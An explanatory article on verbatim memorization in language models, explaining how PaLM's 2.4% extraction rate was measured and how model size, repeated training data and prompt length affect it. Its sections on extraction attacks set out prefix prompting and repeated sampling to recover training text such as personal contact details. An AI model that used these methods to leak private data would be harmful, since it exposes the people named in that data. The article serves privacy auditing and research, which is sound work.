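# Verbatim memorization in Google's PaLM: the effects of model size and repeated training data

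## How researchers test whether a model has memorized its training text

A language model is a computer program that continues the text a user types. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. Its output usually differs from everything in the collection, but sometimes it repeats a passage word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization. Google published a measurement of this for PaLM, which it introduced in April 2022. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, reproduced about 2.4% of the training passages that Chowdhery and colleagues sampled. The meaning of that percentage depends on how they tested the model.

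The first concern about memorization is privacy. A model trained on confidential text, such as private emails, can disclose it to strangers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argued in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that public text carries a risk too. They got OpenAI's GPT-2 to print one person's name, address and phone number. The details were already online as the contact information for a software project, but the model reproduced them outside that context.

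Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) write in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that an output that repeats a protected work may infringe copyright, and so may the model itself, because the memorized text must be stored inside it. Courts disagree about whether the model itself infringes. In July 2026 a Munich court ordered the AI music company Suno to pay damages, as Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema*. The court held that memorizing songs in the model is itself a reproduction, which contradicts a UK ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

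### Tokens, parameters and greedy decoding

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities; the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

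Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters to make this product as large as possible for the training text. The best solution would be to memorize which token follows every opening in the collection. Before 2020, many researchers still expected little copying, because the collections were huge and a model usually passed over them only a few times. GPT-2's average prediction error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. But Carlini and colleagues found that the model had stored a small number of passages almost perfectly, which the average did not reveal.

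To write text, the model picks a next token, appends it and repeats the calculation. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same prompt can give different outputs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time.

### The test, step by step

The usual test is called discoverable extraction. A researcher takes a 100-token passage from the training data and prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, the prefix. The model then generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding. The passage counts as memorized only if all 50 match the rest of the passage, the suffix. Repeating this over thousands of passages gives a memorization rate, the share of passages whose suffix the model reproduces exactly.

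Most later work follows the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which studies how model size, repetition and prompt length affect memorization. It counts a string as extractable if the model produces it when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model produces the number when given the first four words, the number is extractable with four words of context. In the data the study used, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters or 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence. Other studies have used 32 tokens each for the prompt (the prefix) and the continuation (the suffix), and rates from tests of different lengths are not directly comparable. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still describes prefix and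 suffix tests as the common measure.

An exact match over 50 tokens is a demanding standard. Suppose that the model's first choice is correct with the same accuracy at every position, and that the positions are independent of each other. The chance of a perfect suffix is then the accuracy raised to the fiftieth power:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of 50 correct tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 60% |
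| 95% | about 8% |
| 90% | about 0.5% |

In real text, correct predictions cluster rather than occurring independently. Nearly every token in a standard licence follows from the one before, while an ordinary paragraph has places where many continuations would fit. Still, multiplying the probabilities of predicting each token correctly shows why a model can predict language very well in general and fail to reproduce almost every passage. It also shows why success on distinctive text is strong evidence that the model has stored it.

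A yes-or-no test based on greedy decoding also misses some memorized passages. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but the correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so the output diverged and the passage failed the test. If that one token had been corrected, greedy decoding would have reproduced the rest of the suffix. The researchers calculated that sampling randomly from the 40 most probable tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of producing the full suffix. If p is the chance on a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 83% for this passage after ten attempts.

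Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a model would reproduce a passage in ordinary use. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a 50-token suffix in which each token has a probability of 90%. Random sampling would produce the full suffix only about 0.5% of the time, but greedy decoding would produce it every time because it always selects the most probable token. The test therefore measures whether each token in a passage is the most probable one, rather than how often users will see the passage.

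A model can also produce an exact match without having memorized the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) includes a prompt that lists consecutive December dates with their weekdays. A model continues the list correctly through the following week, which requires only knowledge of the calendar. Careful researchers therefore also test the model on control text, which is comparable to the training text but was not used in training, to see how many exact matches arise without memorization.

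### Prompting with known text and extracting unknown text

Discoverable extraction requires the training data, because the researcher prompts the model with the opening of a passage and checks the output against the rest. An outsider who wants to recover a stranger's phone number has neither part, and must find a prompt that works without knowing what the answer looks like. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "extractable memorization" for text that someone can recover without access to the training data. Researchers who prompt with known text are auditing a model under favourable conditions, and Carlini and colleagues say that a practical attacker cannot necessarily do the same.

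*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) shows how much the prompt matters. The researchers gave three open models either the first 50 tokens of training documents or natural sentences that did not occur in the training data, then searched the whole training collection for the outputs. Between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs were complete copies at least 50 tokens long when the prompts came from training documents, compared with at most 0.03% when the prompts were natural sentences.

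When researchers left out the prompt altogether, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did with the prefixes, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and training collection. Most of this text was licences, code and templates that occurred many times in the data. An outsider may therefore obtain memorized text easily without being able to choose which text.

### Why web text repeats itself

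Much of the text on the web is copied from elsewhere on the web. Software projects include the same licence, online shops generate thousands of pages from one template, newspapers print the same agency report under different headlines, and people quote the same famous sentences. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages. They found 61,036 copies of a single 61-word sentence about wedding designs, even though C4's creators had already tried to remove repeated text.

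Deduplication, the removal of repeated material before training, can work on documents or on passages. The simplest method deletes pages that are identical to another page. Another method catches near-identical pages by estimating how many short word sequences two pages share and deleting one if the overlap is high. Both methods compare whole pages, so two pages with different articles and the same copyright notice will both stay in the training data, and the notice will still be repeated. Lowering the overlap threshold would catch more of these cases but would also delete pages whose other contents are unique.

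Removing near-duplicate documents can leave a large amount of repeated text. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the repeated lines left in a collection after this step, treating lines that differed only in their numbers as the same. Lines that occurred once made up 54.2% of the text. Lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1% and were mostly page templates, navigation menus, legal notices and advertisements.

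Finding repeated passages takes more computation. Lee and colleagues built a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the collection that places identical stretches of text next to each other. They then removed repeats of 50 tokens or more. More recently, developers have combined the approaches. For the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), they removed exact copies from the web data, then near copies, then repeated passages, which reduced it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

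### What was known by early 2022

Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of memorization in 2020, using GPT-2. They did not have the model's training data, so they could not use the prefix test. Instead, they generated 600,000 samples, some with no prompt and some after a few words from unrelated web pages, and ranked them by signs of memorization. One sign was that GPT-2 gave the text a high probability even though a standard compression program could not shorten it much. They chose 1,800 candidates from the top of the rankings, searched for them online, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They found that 604 were memorized.

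News stories formed the largest group, with 109 examples, followed by log files and error reports with 79 and licences and legal notices with 54. Names of private individuals appeared in 46 examples, and contact details of people or businesses in 32. The examples proved that extraction was possible without access to the training data. The count is not a memorization rate, because the researchers chose candidates that looked suspicious, and an unknown number of memorized passages never appeared in the samples.

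Lee and colleagues supplied the experiment on repetition the following year. They trained models of the same design, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. Each model then generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a stretch of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. After one pass through the data the proportions were as follows:

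| Training data | Share of generated tokens that were memorized |
|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% |
| Repeated 50-token passages removed | 0.138% |

After one pass through the training data, deduplication had cut copied output at least tenfold; after a second pass, the reduction was between six and nine times. The models trained on deduplicated data also predicted new text about as well as those trained on the original data, or better. Only the data differed, not the design of the models, so the drop in copying is good evidence that repetition causes memorization. The deduplicated models still copied some text, and did so more often when prompted with the kinds of passages that had been duplicated in the original data.

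In February 2022 Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how steeply verbatim output rises with repetition in the training data. They counted how many times each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data, and then how often models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generated it without a prompt. On average, the models generated a sequence that occurred 10 times about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If they had generated sequences in proportion to their frequency in the training data, the ratio would have been 10. The models hardly ever generated sequences that occurred only once.

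This comparison is weaker evidence of causation than Lee's because it uses different passages, and text that occurs many times is often formulaic and easy to predict anyway. Kandpal and colleagues therefore also tested two of Lee's models and found that the one trained on deduplicated data emitted about a twentieth as much training text as the other, by their measure.

The factor of 1,000 can't be assumed to apply to discoverable extraction. In free generation, a model has to begin a passage by chance before it can continue it, and repetition makes both steps more likely. The prefix test supplies the beginning and checks only whether the continuation is exact, so a passage can pass even if the model would almost never start it unprompted.

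## February 2022: Carlini and colleagues measure size, repetition and prompt length

By early 2022 researchers had good evidence that repetition in the training data makes a model copy more, but most of it came from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters generating text without a prompt. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran the prefix test on larger models and varied the number of parameters, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prefix. The memorization rate rose with all three.

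Carlini and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of four models that the research group EleutherAI built to the same general design, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI had published the training data, so the researchers could look up what the models were trained on. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes this collection, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code.

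### Two samples from the same data

The Pile holds more than 800 gigabytes of text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that testing all of it on the largest model would take one graphics processor over 30 years, so they used a sample.

A uniform random sample of the Pile would include too few heavily repeated passages to measure how repetition affects memorization. Passages become exponentially rarer as their duplication count rises, and a random draw of 50,000 passages covers at most 0.02% of the collection.

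The researchers therefore built a duplicate-normalized sample, in which every level of duplication has equal weight. They grouped passages into narrow ranges by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each range. They repeated this for ten passage lengths up to 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 passages. The last 50 tokens of each passage served as the suffix and the rest as the prefix.

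They also tested a uniform sample of 100,000 passages, each 100 to 1,000 tokens long. Only the rate in this sample estimates how much of the Pile a model can reproduce, because the duplicate-normalized sample contains far more repeated text than the Pile does.

### Larger models reproduced more

On the duplicate-normalized sample, the memorization rate rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This is a log-linear relationship: multiplying the cause by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the effect. If M is the memorization rate in percent and N the number of parameters, then

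M = a + 19 × log₁₀ N

where a is a constant. The line accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the rates (R² = 99.8%). That is a very close fit, though to only four models, and the line must bend eventually because no rate can exceed 100%. The highest rates in this comparison of model sizes were about 60%.

The researchers also counted how many passages each model reproduced from 50-token prefixes:

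| GPT-Neo model | Passages it reproduced | Of these, passages the 6-billion model missed |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4,812 | 293 |
| 1.3 billion | 10,391 | 1,001 |
| 2.7 billion | 12,148 | 1,426 |
| 6 billion | 14,792 | – |

The largest model reproduced about three times as many passages as the smallest, but it did not reproduce everything the smaller ones did. One passage about a transport conference contained the cut-off word "Kingdo". The smallest model copied the error, while the two largest corrected it to "Kingdom" and so did not reproduce the passage exactly.

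A larger model might also score higher simply because it predicts all text better. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different web collection, WebText. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Better general prediction therefore cannot explain the whole rise in GPT-Neo's scores with model size.

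GPT-2 is an imperfect control. One part of the Pile, like GPT-2's training data, WebText, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. GPT-2 had therefore probably seen some of the test passages, and may have memorized some of the 6% it completed. But Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicts many parts of the Pile poorly, including academic writing. A model trained on similar text, but not on these passages, would probably have completed more than 6% of them. This could explain part of the 34-point gap but hardly most of it, since even a model that predicts text well seldom gets 50 tokens of distinctive text exactly right.

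Better prediction also helps a model memorize. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took copies of the same model saved at different points in its training and trained each further on data that included new passages, repeated equally often. Copies from later in training predicted language better and generally memorized longer stretches, though all the copies had the same number of parameters. Size may therefore increase memorization partly by improving prediction, because a model has less to store about a passage if it can already predict most of it.

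The GPT-Neo models also differ in more than size. Other developers built the 6-billion version, called GPT-J, and arranged its layers differently. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) found no public model family that met all their requirements, which included a consistent design across sizes and the same training data in the same order, so they trained their own. The slope of 19 points therefore describes these four models well but is a less certain estimate of the effect of size alone.

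Ishihara's 2023 survey, *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, notes that other researchers found the same pattern when they counted close matches as well as exact ones.

### The slope depends on the sample

On the duplicate-normalized sample, doubling a model's size adds about 5.7 percentage points, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30 and 19 × 0.30 = 5.7.

The uniform sample gives a much smaller figure. With 950-token prefixes, the smallest GPT-Neo model reproduced about 4% of suffixes and the largest nearly 7%. The largest model has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is 1.68 factors of ten, so the rise of 3 points amounts to about 1.8 points per tenfold increase:

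| Sample | Rise from smallest to largest model | Rise per tenfold increase | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-normalized | about 32 points (from the slope) | 19 points | 5.7 points |
| Uniform, 950-token prefixes | about 3 points | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |

The models and the suffix length are the same in both rows. The uniform test used longer prefixes, which should have raised its rates. The main difference is how much repeated text each sample contains.

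Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a larger model raises the rate from 40% to 70% on heavily repeated passages and from 0.5% to 1% on all others. If half the sample is heavily repeated, the overall rate rises from about 20% to 36%. If only 2% is heavily repeated, it rises from about 1.3% to 2.4%. The same pair of models therefore gives a slope of about 15 points on the first sample and 1 point on the second. A slope means little unless the researchers also report how they chose the passages.

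The 7% includes text that a model could predict without having memorized it, since the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 completed about 2% of the same passages. From the uniform sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from GPT-2.

### Repeated passages were easier to extract

The memorization rate also rose log-linearly with the number of copies of a passage in the training data, over a range of 2 to 900. The models seldom reproduced passages that appeared only a few times but often reproduced those that appeared hundreds of times.

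This log-linear rise, in which going from 10 copies to 100 adds as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000, looks gentler than the thousandfold rise that Kandpal and colleagues found between one copy and ten. Xiong and colleagues describe that earlier result as superlinear, meaning that output grows faster than the number of copies. The two findings are compatible because Kandpal and colleagues measured unprompted output, whereas the prefix test measures a share of passages, which cannot exceed 100%.

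The test also undercounts copying of repeated text. If the same prefix occurs in several places with different continuations, a model can reproduce one continuation exactly and still fail because the test checks for another. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% matched a continuation somewhere in the Pile. The gap reached 28.4 percentage points at 2,200 copies. Carlini and colleagues kept the narrower test because searching the whole Pile for every output took too much computation.

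A few passages passed with only two copies, but many of these were easy to complete, such as code with a regular pattern. Huang and colleagues examined similar cases in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, where 94% of the memorized passages recurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They inspected the remaining 6% and concluded that the model had not really memorized them from a single occurrence. Just over half were templates whose variable content usually appeared in the prompt. Others were number sequences or slight variants of text elsewhere in the data.

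They then inserted new passages into the training data once each. Even at its peak, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce an average of only about 12 consecutive tokens from them. This supports Carlini and colleagues' conclusion that models of this size rarely memorize text that appears only once in their training data.

### Longer prompts revealed more

The third log-linear relationship is between prompt length and the share of passages reproduced. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the duplicate-normalized passages when given a 50-token prefix and 65% when given a 450-token prefix. If the relationship is log-linear between these two points, doubling the prefix length adds about 10 percentage points.

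A longer prompt is more specific to one passage, so it raises the probability of that passage's continuation without changing what the model has stored. Some memorized text appears only under the right conditions, which Carlini and colleagues called the discoverability phenomenon. An attacker who does not know the first 450 tokens of a document will miss much of what the model could reproduce, and a company could reduce the risk by limiting prompt length. But an auditor who uses short prompts will miss the same text and may conclude that the model is safer than it is.

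To check whether longer passages were simply easier to memorize, the researchers compared passages of different total lengths at the same prompt length and found almost no difference. However, GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, was nearly twice as accurate on the uniform sample with 950-token prompts as with 50-token prompts. Some of the gain from a longer prompt therefore reflects better prediction in general rather than additional memorization.

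Later studies mostly agree that longer prompts reveal more memorized text. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports this effect in Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* compares prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a uniform sample of 50,000 web passages. Longer prefixes raised the probability of the true suffix in all three models. They also made the result more stable when the researchers placed an unrelated document before the prefix.

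In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found an exception. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web text mixed with public-domain books, repeating some book excerpts up to 128 times. When the prefix came from the very start of an excerpt, short prefixes produced the most copying, and longer ones reduced it in the smaller models. When the prefix began 64 or 128 tokens later, longer prefixes increased copying considerably, but it never reached the level seen with prefixes from the start.

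In this experiment, every copy of an excerpt began at the first position in the text the model was processing, so the models could learn to associate the excerpt with that position. Because repeated passages on the web appear at many different points in documents, the exception may be less common in ordinary training data. It still shows that a passage's position can matter as well as the prompt's length.

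### Where the pattern weakened

Carlini and colleagues repeated their tests on other models. The effect of size held up better than the effect of repetition.

They first tested T5, a family of models with 77 million to 11 billion parameters, trained on the C4 web collection. T5 doesn't learn by continuing text, but by restoring the 15% of tokens removed at random from each passage. The researchers therefore changed the test and counted a passage as memorized if the model filled every gap correctly. For a 200-token passage, this meant restoring 30 tokens from the other 170.

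Larger T5 models again memorized more, but all of them memorized far less than GPT-Neo. The 3-billion-parameter T5 model restored 3.5% of passages that had 100 copies in its training data, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced 53.6%. The researchers suggested, without testing it, that T5 benefits less from repetition because the gaps it must fill fall in different places in each copy, whereas GPT-Neo is trained on the same predictions every time. The two models also had different training data and were tested differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

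Repetition had no consistent effect in T5. The models memorized at least 6.2% of passages with 138 to 158 copies, but at most 5.1% of those with 159 to 196, a difference too large to be chance. The researchers found that most passages in the less-repeated group consisted largely of spaces and other blank characters, which are easy to predict.

Larger models of this type do not always memorize more. *Shared Path* (2025) found that the largest version tested of mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, memorized less than a smaller one. In mGPT, a multilingual model that continues text as GPT-Neo does, exact matches instead rose from 0.32% at 1.3 billion parameters to 1.56% at 13 billion.

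The second test used the three models that Lee and colleagues had trained on the original and deduplicated versions of C4. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the model trained on data with repeated 50-token strings removed reproduced 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original. Deduplication reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies, but not of those with more, and memorization rose sharply for passages with more than about 400.

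Carlini and colleagues suspected that deduplication had missed some copies, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes uses a simplified definition of a duplicate. Later work makes this plausible. According to *Merlin* (2026), a 2024 study by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that near-copies add about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies do. A filter for exact matches would miss near-copies. The most repeated passages may also be formulaic enough for a model to complete without having memorized them.

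Before presenting their study at a conference in 2023, Carlini and colleagues added OPT, a model family that Meta had released in May 2022. Memorization in OPT again increased with model size and repetition, but the effect was the weakest in the study, orders of magnitude smaller than in GPT-Neo. The researchers suggested that Meta's careful preparation of the data and training may have reduced memorization, or that slight differences between the training data and the test passages may have changed what the models memorized.

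Meta's account is consistent with both. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report removing near-duplicate documents, which they found were especially common in the Pile. A passage with hundreds of copies in the Pile may therefore have had far fewer in OPT's training data. They also used only 8 of the Pile's 22 parts, which together make up about 43% of its text, and left out the computer code, where licences and standard files often recur. They altered the spacing in the parts they kept, which can change a passage's token sequence and prevent an exact match.

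The OPT result is weak evidence against an effect of repetition, because the number of times a sequence appears in the Pile may differ from the number of times it appears in OPT's training data. Hayes and colleagues note that Meta has not released full information about that data, so outside researchers cannot easily recount the copies.

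## April 2022: what the PaLM test found and what its 2.4% means

Google introduced PaLM two months after Carlini and colleagues published their scaling study. Its researchers ran the same kind of prefix test on their own training data, giving the model the first 50 tokens of sampled passages and checking whether it continued them exactly. The 540-billion-parameter model did so for about 2.4% of the passages. The smaller PaLM models reproduced fewer, and heavily repeated passages were far more likely than others to be reproduced exactly. These findings, and the details of PaLM's training below, come from secondary reports, not the PaLM paper itself.

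### Three sizes, one set of training data

Papernotes' *PaLM*, an unsigned summary of the paper, describes three models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Google trained all of them on the same 780 billion tokens, with the same vocabulary and most of the same methods. Half of this text was social media conversations in many languages, and 27% was filtered web pages. English books made up 13%, computer code 5%, Wikipedia 4% and English news 1%.

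Because the PaLM models share a design, they are a cleaner test of the effect of size than the GPT-Neo models, the largest of which came from different developers. Each PaLM model also trained on the data only once, so it saw a passage repeatedly only if the data contained several copies of it. The effect of repetition is harder to interpret, because Lee and colleagues had removed copies to see what would change, but Google did not.

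According to Papernotes, Katherine Lee and Daphne Ippolito were among the three people who handled PaLM's memorization tests. Both had also worked on Carlini's study. The PaLM result extends that study to a much larger model and a different collection of text, but because the two studies share researchers, it is not an independent replication.

Stella Biderman, a mathematician who worked with EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-Neo, commented on the paper when it appeared. In *Thoughts on Google's PaLM, a 540B parameter language model* (Biderman, 2022), she wrote that the PaLM team had reproduced Carlini's equation very closely, although such curves usually vary with the choice of model. She found it interesting that the pattern might hold across different training data, but said it was too early to draw conclusions. Earlier in the thread, she had criticized the common practice of drawing straight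 lines through three data points. PaLM's three sizes are enough to show that memorization rose with size, but not to establish the exact shape of the curve.

The lower rate that some later papers appear to give for PaLM does not contradict the 2.4%, because it does not describe the 2022 model. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, write that a study of PaLM found about 1% with prompts of about 50 tokens, but they cite the 2023 technical report on PaLM 2, a later model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, cite the same report when they put the rate for many language models at roughly 1%.

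### PaLM and well-known texts

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, prompted the 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter PaLM models with 100 words from texts they expected the models to have memorized. These were open-source licences, famous speeches and monologues, openings of novels, and song lyrics. The larger model reproduced much more than the smaller one.

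The researchers counted close copies as well as exact ones. They defined a close copy as a continuation with a BLEU score above 0.75. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also altered the prompts by doubling the spaces or changing all the text to lowercase or capitals. The models still often continued the original text, though least often when the prompt was in capitals.

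This experiment supports an effect of model size, but only for a narrow class of text. Famous speeches and standard licences occur many times on the web, so the result does not show how size affects passages that occur once. The researchers also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that were reportedly the same size but differed considerably in what they reproduced. Training data and methods can evidently matter a good deal even when size does not change.

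### Why 2.4% is not comparable with the GPT-Neo rates

Carlini and colleagues and the PaLM team both found that memorization increases with model size and repetition in the training data, but they measured their percentages under different conditions. The largest GPT-Neo model's 33% came from 50-token prefixes, the same length as PaLM's, but from a sample with far more repeated text than the Pile contains. The same model's figure of nearly 7% came from a uniform sample, but with 950-token prefixes, 19 times as long as PaLM's. The training data also differed, since social media conversations made up half of PaLM's data but not half of the Pile.

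The 2.4% figure therefore doesn't show that PaLM memorized less than a model with a ninetieth of its parameters. For the same reason, the GPT-Neo trend can't be extrapolated to PaLM's test. That trend rises 19 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size, so extending it from 6 billion to 540 billion parameters would predict a rate of about 70% for PaLM, but only on a duplicate-normalized sample of the Pile.

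If the PaLM team drew its passages at random, the 2.4% rate implies that the model could reproduce about 19 billion of its 780 billion training tokens. The amount of distinct text would be much smaller, because a random sample counts every copy separately. A licence that occurs 10,000 times has 10,000 chances of entering the sample, and a model that has memorized it will reproduce it each time it is drawn.

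### How repeated text can dominate the average

Some invented numbers show how strongly repetition can affect an overall rate. Suppose that a model reproduces 0.5% of ordinary passages and 20% of heavily repeated ones, and that heavily repeated passages make up a tenth of the data. The overall rate is then

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 20% = 0.45% + 2.00% = 2.45%

The repeated tenth supplies about four fifths of all the matches. The table compares this collection with two others, also invented:

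| | Repeated share of the data | Rate on repeated passages | Rate on other passages | Overall rate | Share of matches from repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection A | 10% | 20% | 0.5% | 2.45% | 82% |
| Collection B | 2% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.89% | 45% |
| Collection C | 2% | 20% | 2.1% | 2.46% | 16% |

The model is no better at memorizing either kind of passage in A than in B, but its overall rate is almost three times as high in A. A developer who removed most of the repeated text could therefore report a large improvement even if the model still memorized ordinary passages just as often.

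Collections A and C have nearly the same overall rate, but in C the model reproduces ordinary passages about four times as often as in A. The rate for ordinary passages matters more for privacy, because a private letter is likely to occur once and a software licence thousands of times. PaLM's 2.4% is compatible with either pattern. PaLM reproduced repeated passages far more often, so its rate was not uniform, but we can't tell from the overall percentage how much of it came from rare text.

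### Could the matches be predictable text?

PaLM may have predicted some of the 2.4% without memorizing it, but the length of the suffix limits how often this could happen. Nasr and colleagues looked for overlaps between news articles written after the largest training collections were built. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared stretch longer than 25 tokens. To be safe, they required matches of 50 tokens in their own tests. Their check shows that separate writers rarely produce the same 50 tokens by chance, but it does not cover lists, templates and other text that follows a rule.

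Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured the problem with control text. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data. For comparison they used matched Wikipedia passages that the model had not seen, with the same kind of prompt and greedy decoding:

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from control text | Control rate as a share of the training rate |
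|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

Prediction alone could have produced almost a quarter of the apparent memorization with 10-token suffixes and about a twentieth with 50-token suffixes. PaLM's test used 50-token suffixes, so prediction is unlikely to explain most of its matches.

The 5% still can't be used to correct PaLM's result. Wikipedia articles are mostly prose, whereas PaLM's data also included code and web pages, where number sequences and templates are more common. GPT-2 scored about 2% on Carlini's uniform sample, compared with nearly 7% for the largest GPT-Neo model. This suggests that predictable text made up a larger share in that sample, although the prefixes were much longer.

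Cooper and colleagues also propose a way to decide whether a single passage is memorized. They calculate the probability that the model will generate it, do the same for N control passages, and compute

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls reaches the passage's score, p is 0.001. A researcher who accepts false positives at a rate of 1 in 1,000 can then call the passage memorized. The method depends on controls that resemble the test passage in source, format and length. A passage that fails the test may still be memorized in a way that this prompt does not bring out.

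Predictable text also does little to explain why larger models memorize more. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorized passages into highly duplicated text, text that follows a repeating or incrementing template, and rarer text that does neither. Across models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the number of memorized template passages barely rose, because the smallest models could already complete them. The rarer kind grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorized passages in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. If PaLM behaved similarly, better completion of lists and templates was not the main reason for its largest version's higher memorization rate.

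### What an exact greedy match misses

To see how much memorized text greedy decoding misses, Hayes and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to produce each suffix at least once in repeated random sampling. They used Pythia models and emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Maximum with repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
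| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Repeated sampling found about seven times as many passages as greedy decoding in the smaller model and five times as many in the larger one. Both methods found more memorization in the larger model. The gap between the methods also grew, from 7.7 to 13.0 percentage points, so greedy decoding missed more text in the larger model. If PaLM behaves similarly, 2.4% understates what a persistent user with the right prefixes could extract, but we can't calculate by how much from the Enron results, which come from a different model and collection.

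Rearranging the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the number n that an attacker needs for a chance c of at least one success, where p is again the chance on a single attempt:

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For the Pythia passage with a 16.2% chance per attempt, 27 attempts give a 99% chance of producing it at least once. Researchers can compute the chance per attempt, p, directly from the model's token probabilities, without generating all those outputs. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the results matched its predictions. A few failed attempts offer little protection when an attacker can verify the answer elsewhere, for example by trying a phone number or a credit card number.

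Counting only exact matches misses near copies. When Ippolito and colleagues rescored the prefix test on GPT-Neo with their BLEU threshold, they counted up to twice as many memorized passages. They then blocked the models from writing any 10-token sequence that occurred at least 10 times in the Pile, but the models still produced near copies with altered spacing, a misspelling, or "&" in place of "and". The researchers warn that their threshold is imprecise and that a human reader might not regard every match as a copy.

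However, the greedy rate can be higher than the rate of copying in ordinary use, because many commercial models choose tokens partly at random and few users begin by typing 50 consecutive tokens from a training document. PaLM's 2.4% is a rate per training passage tested, not the share of its answers that contained copied text.

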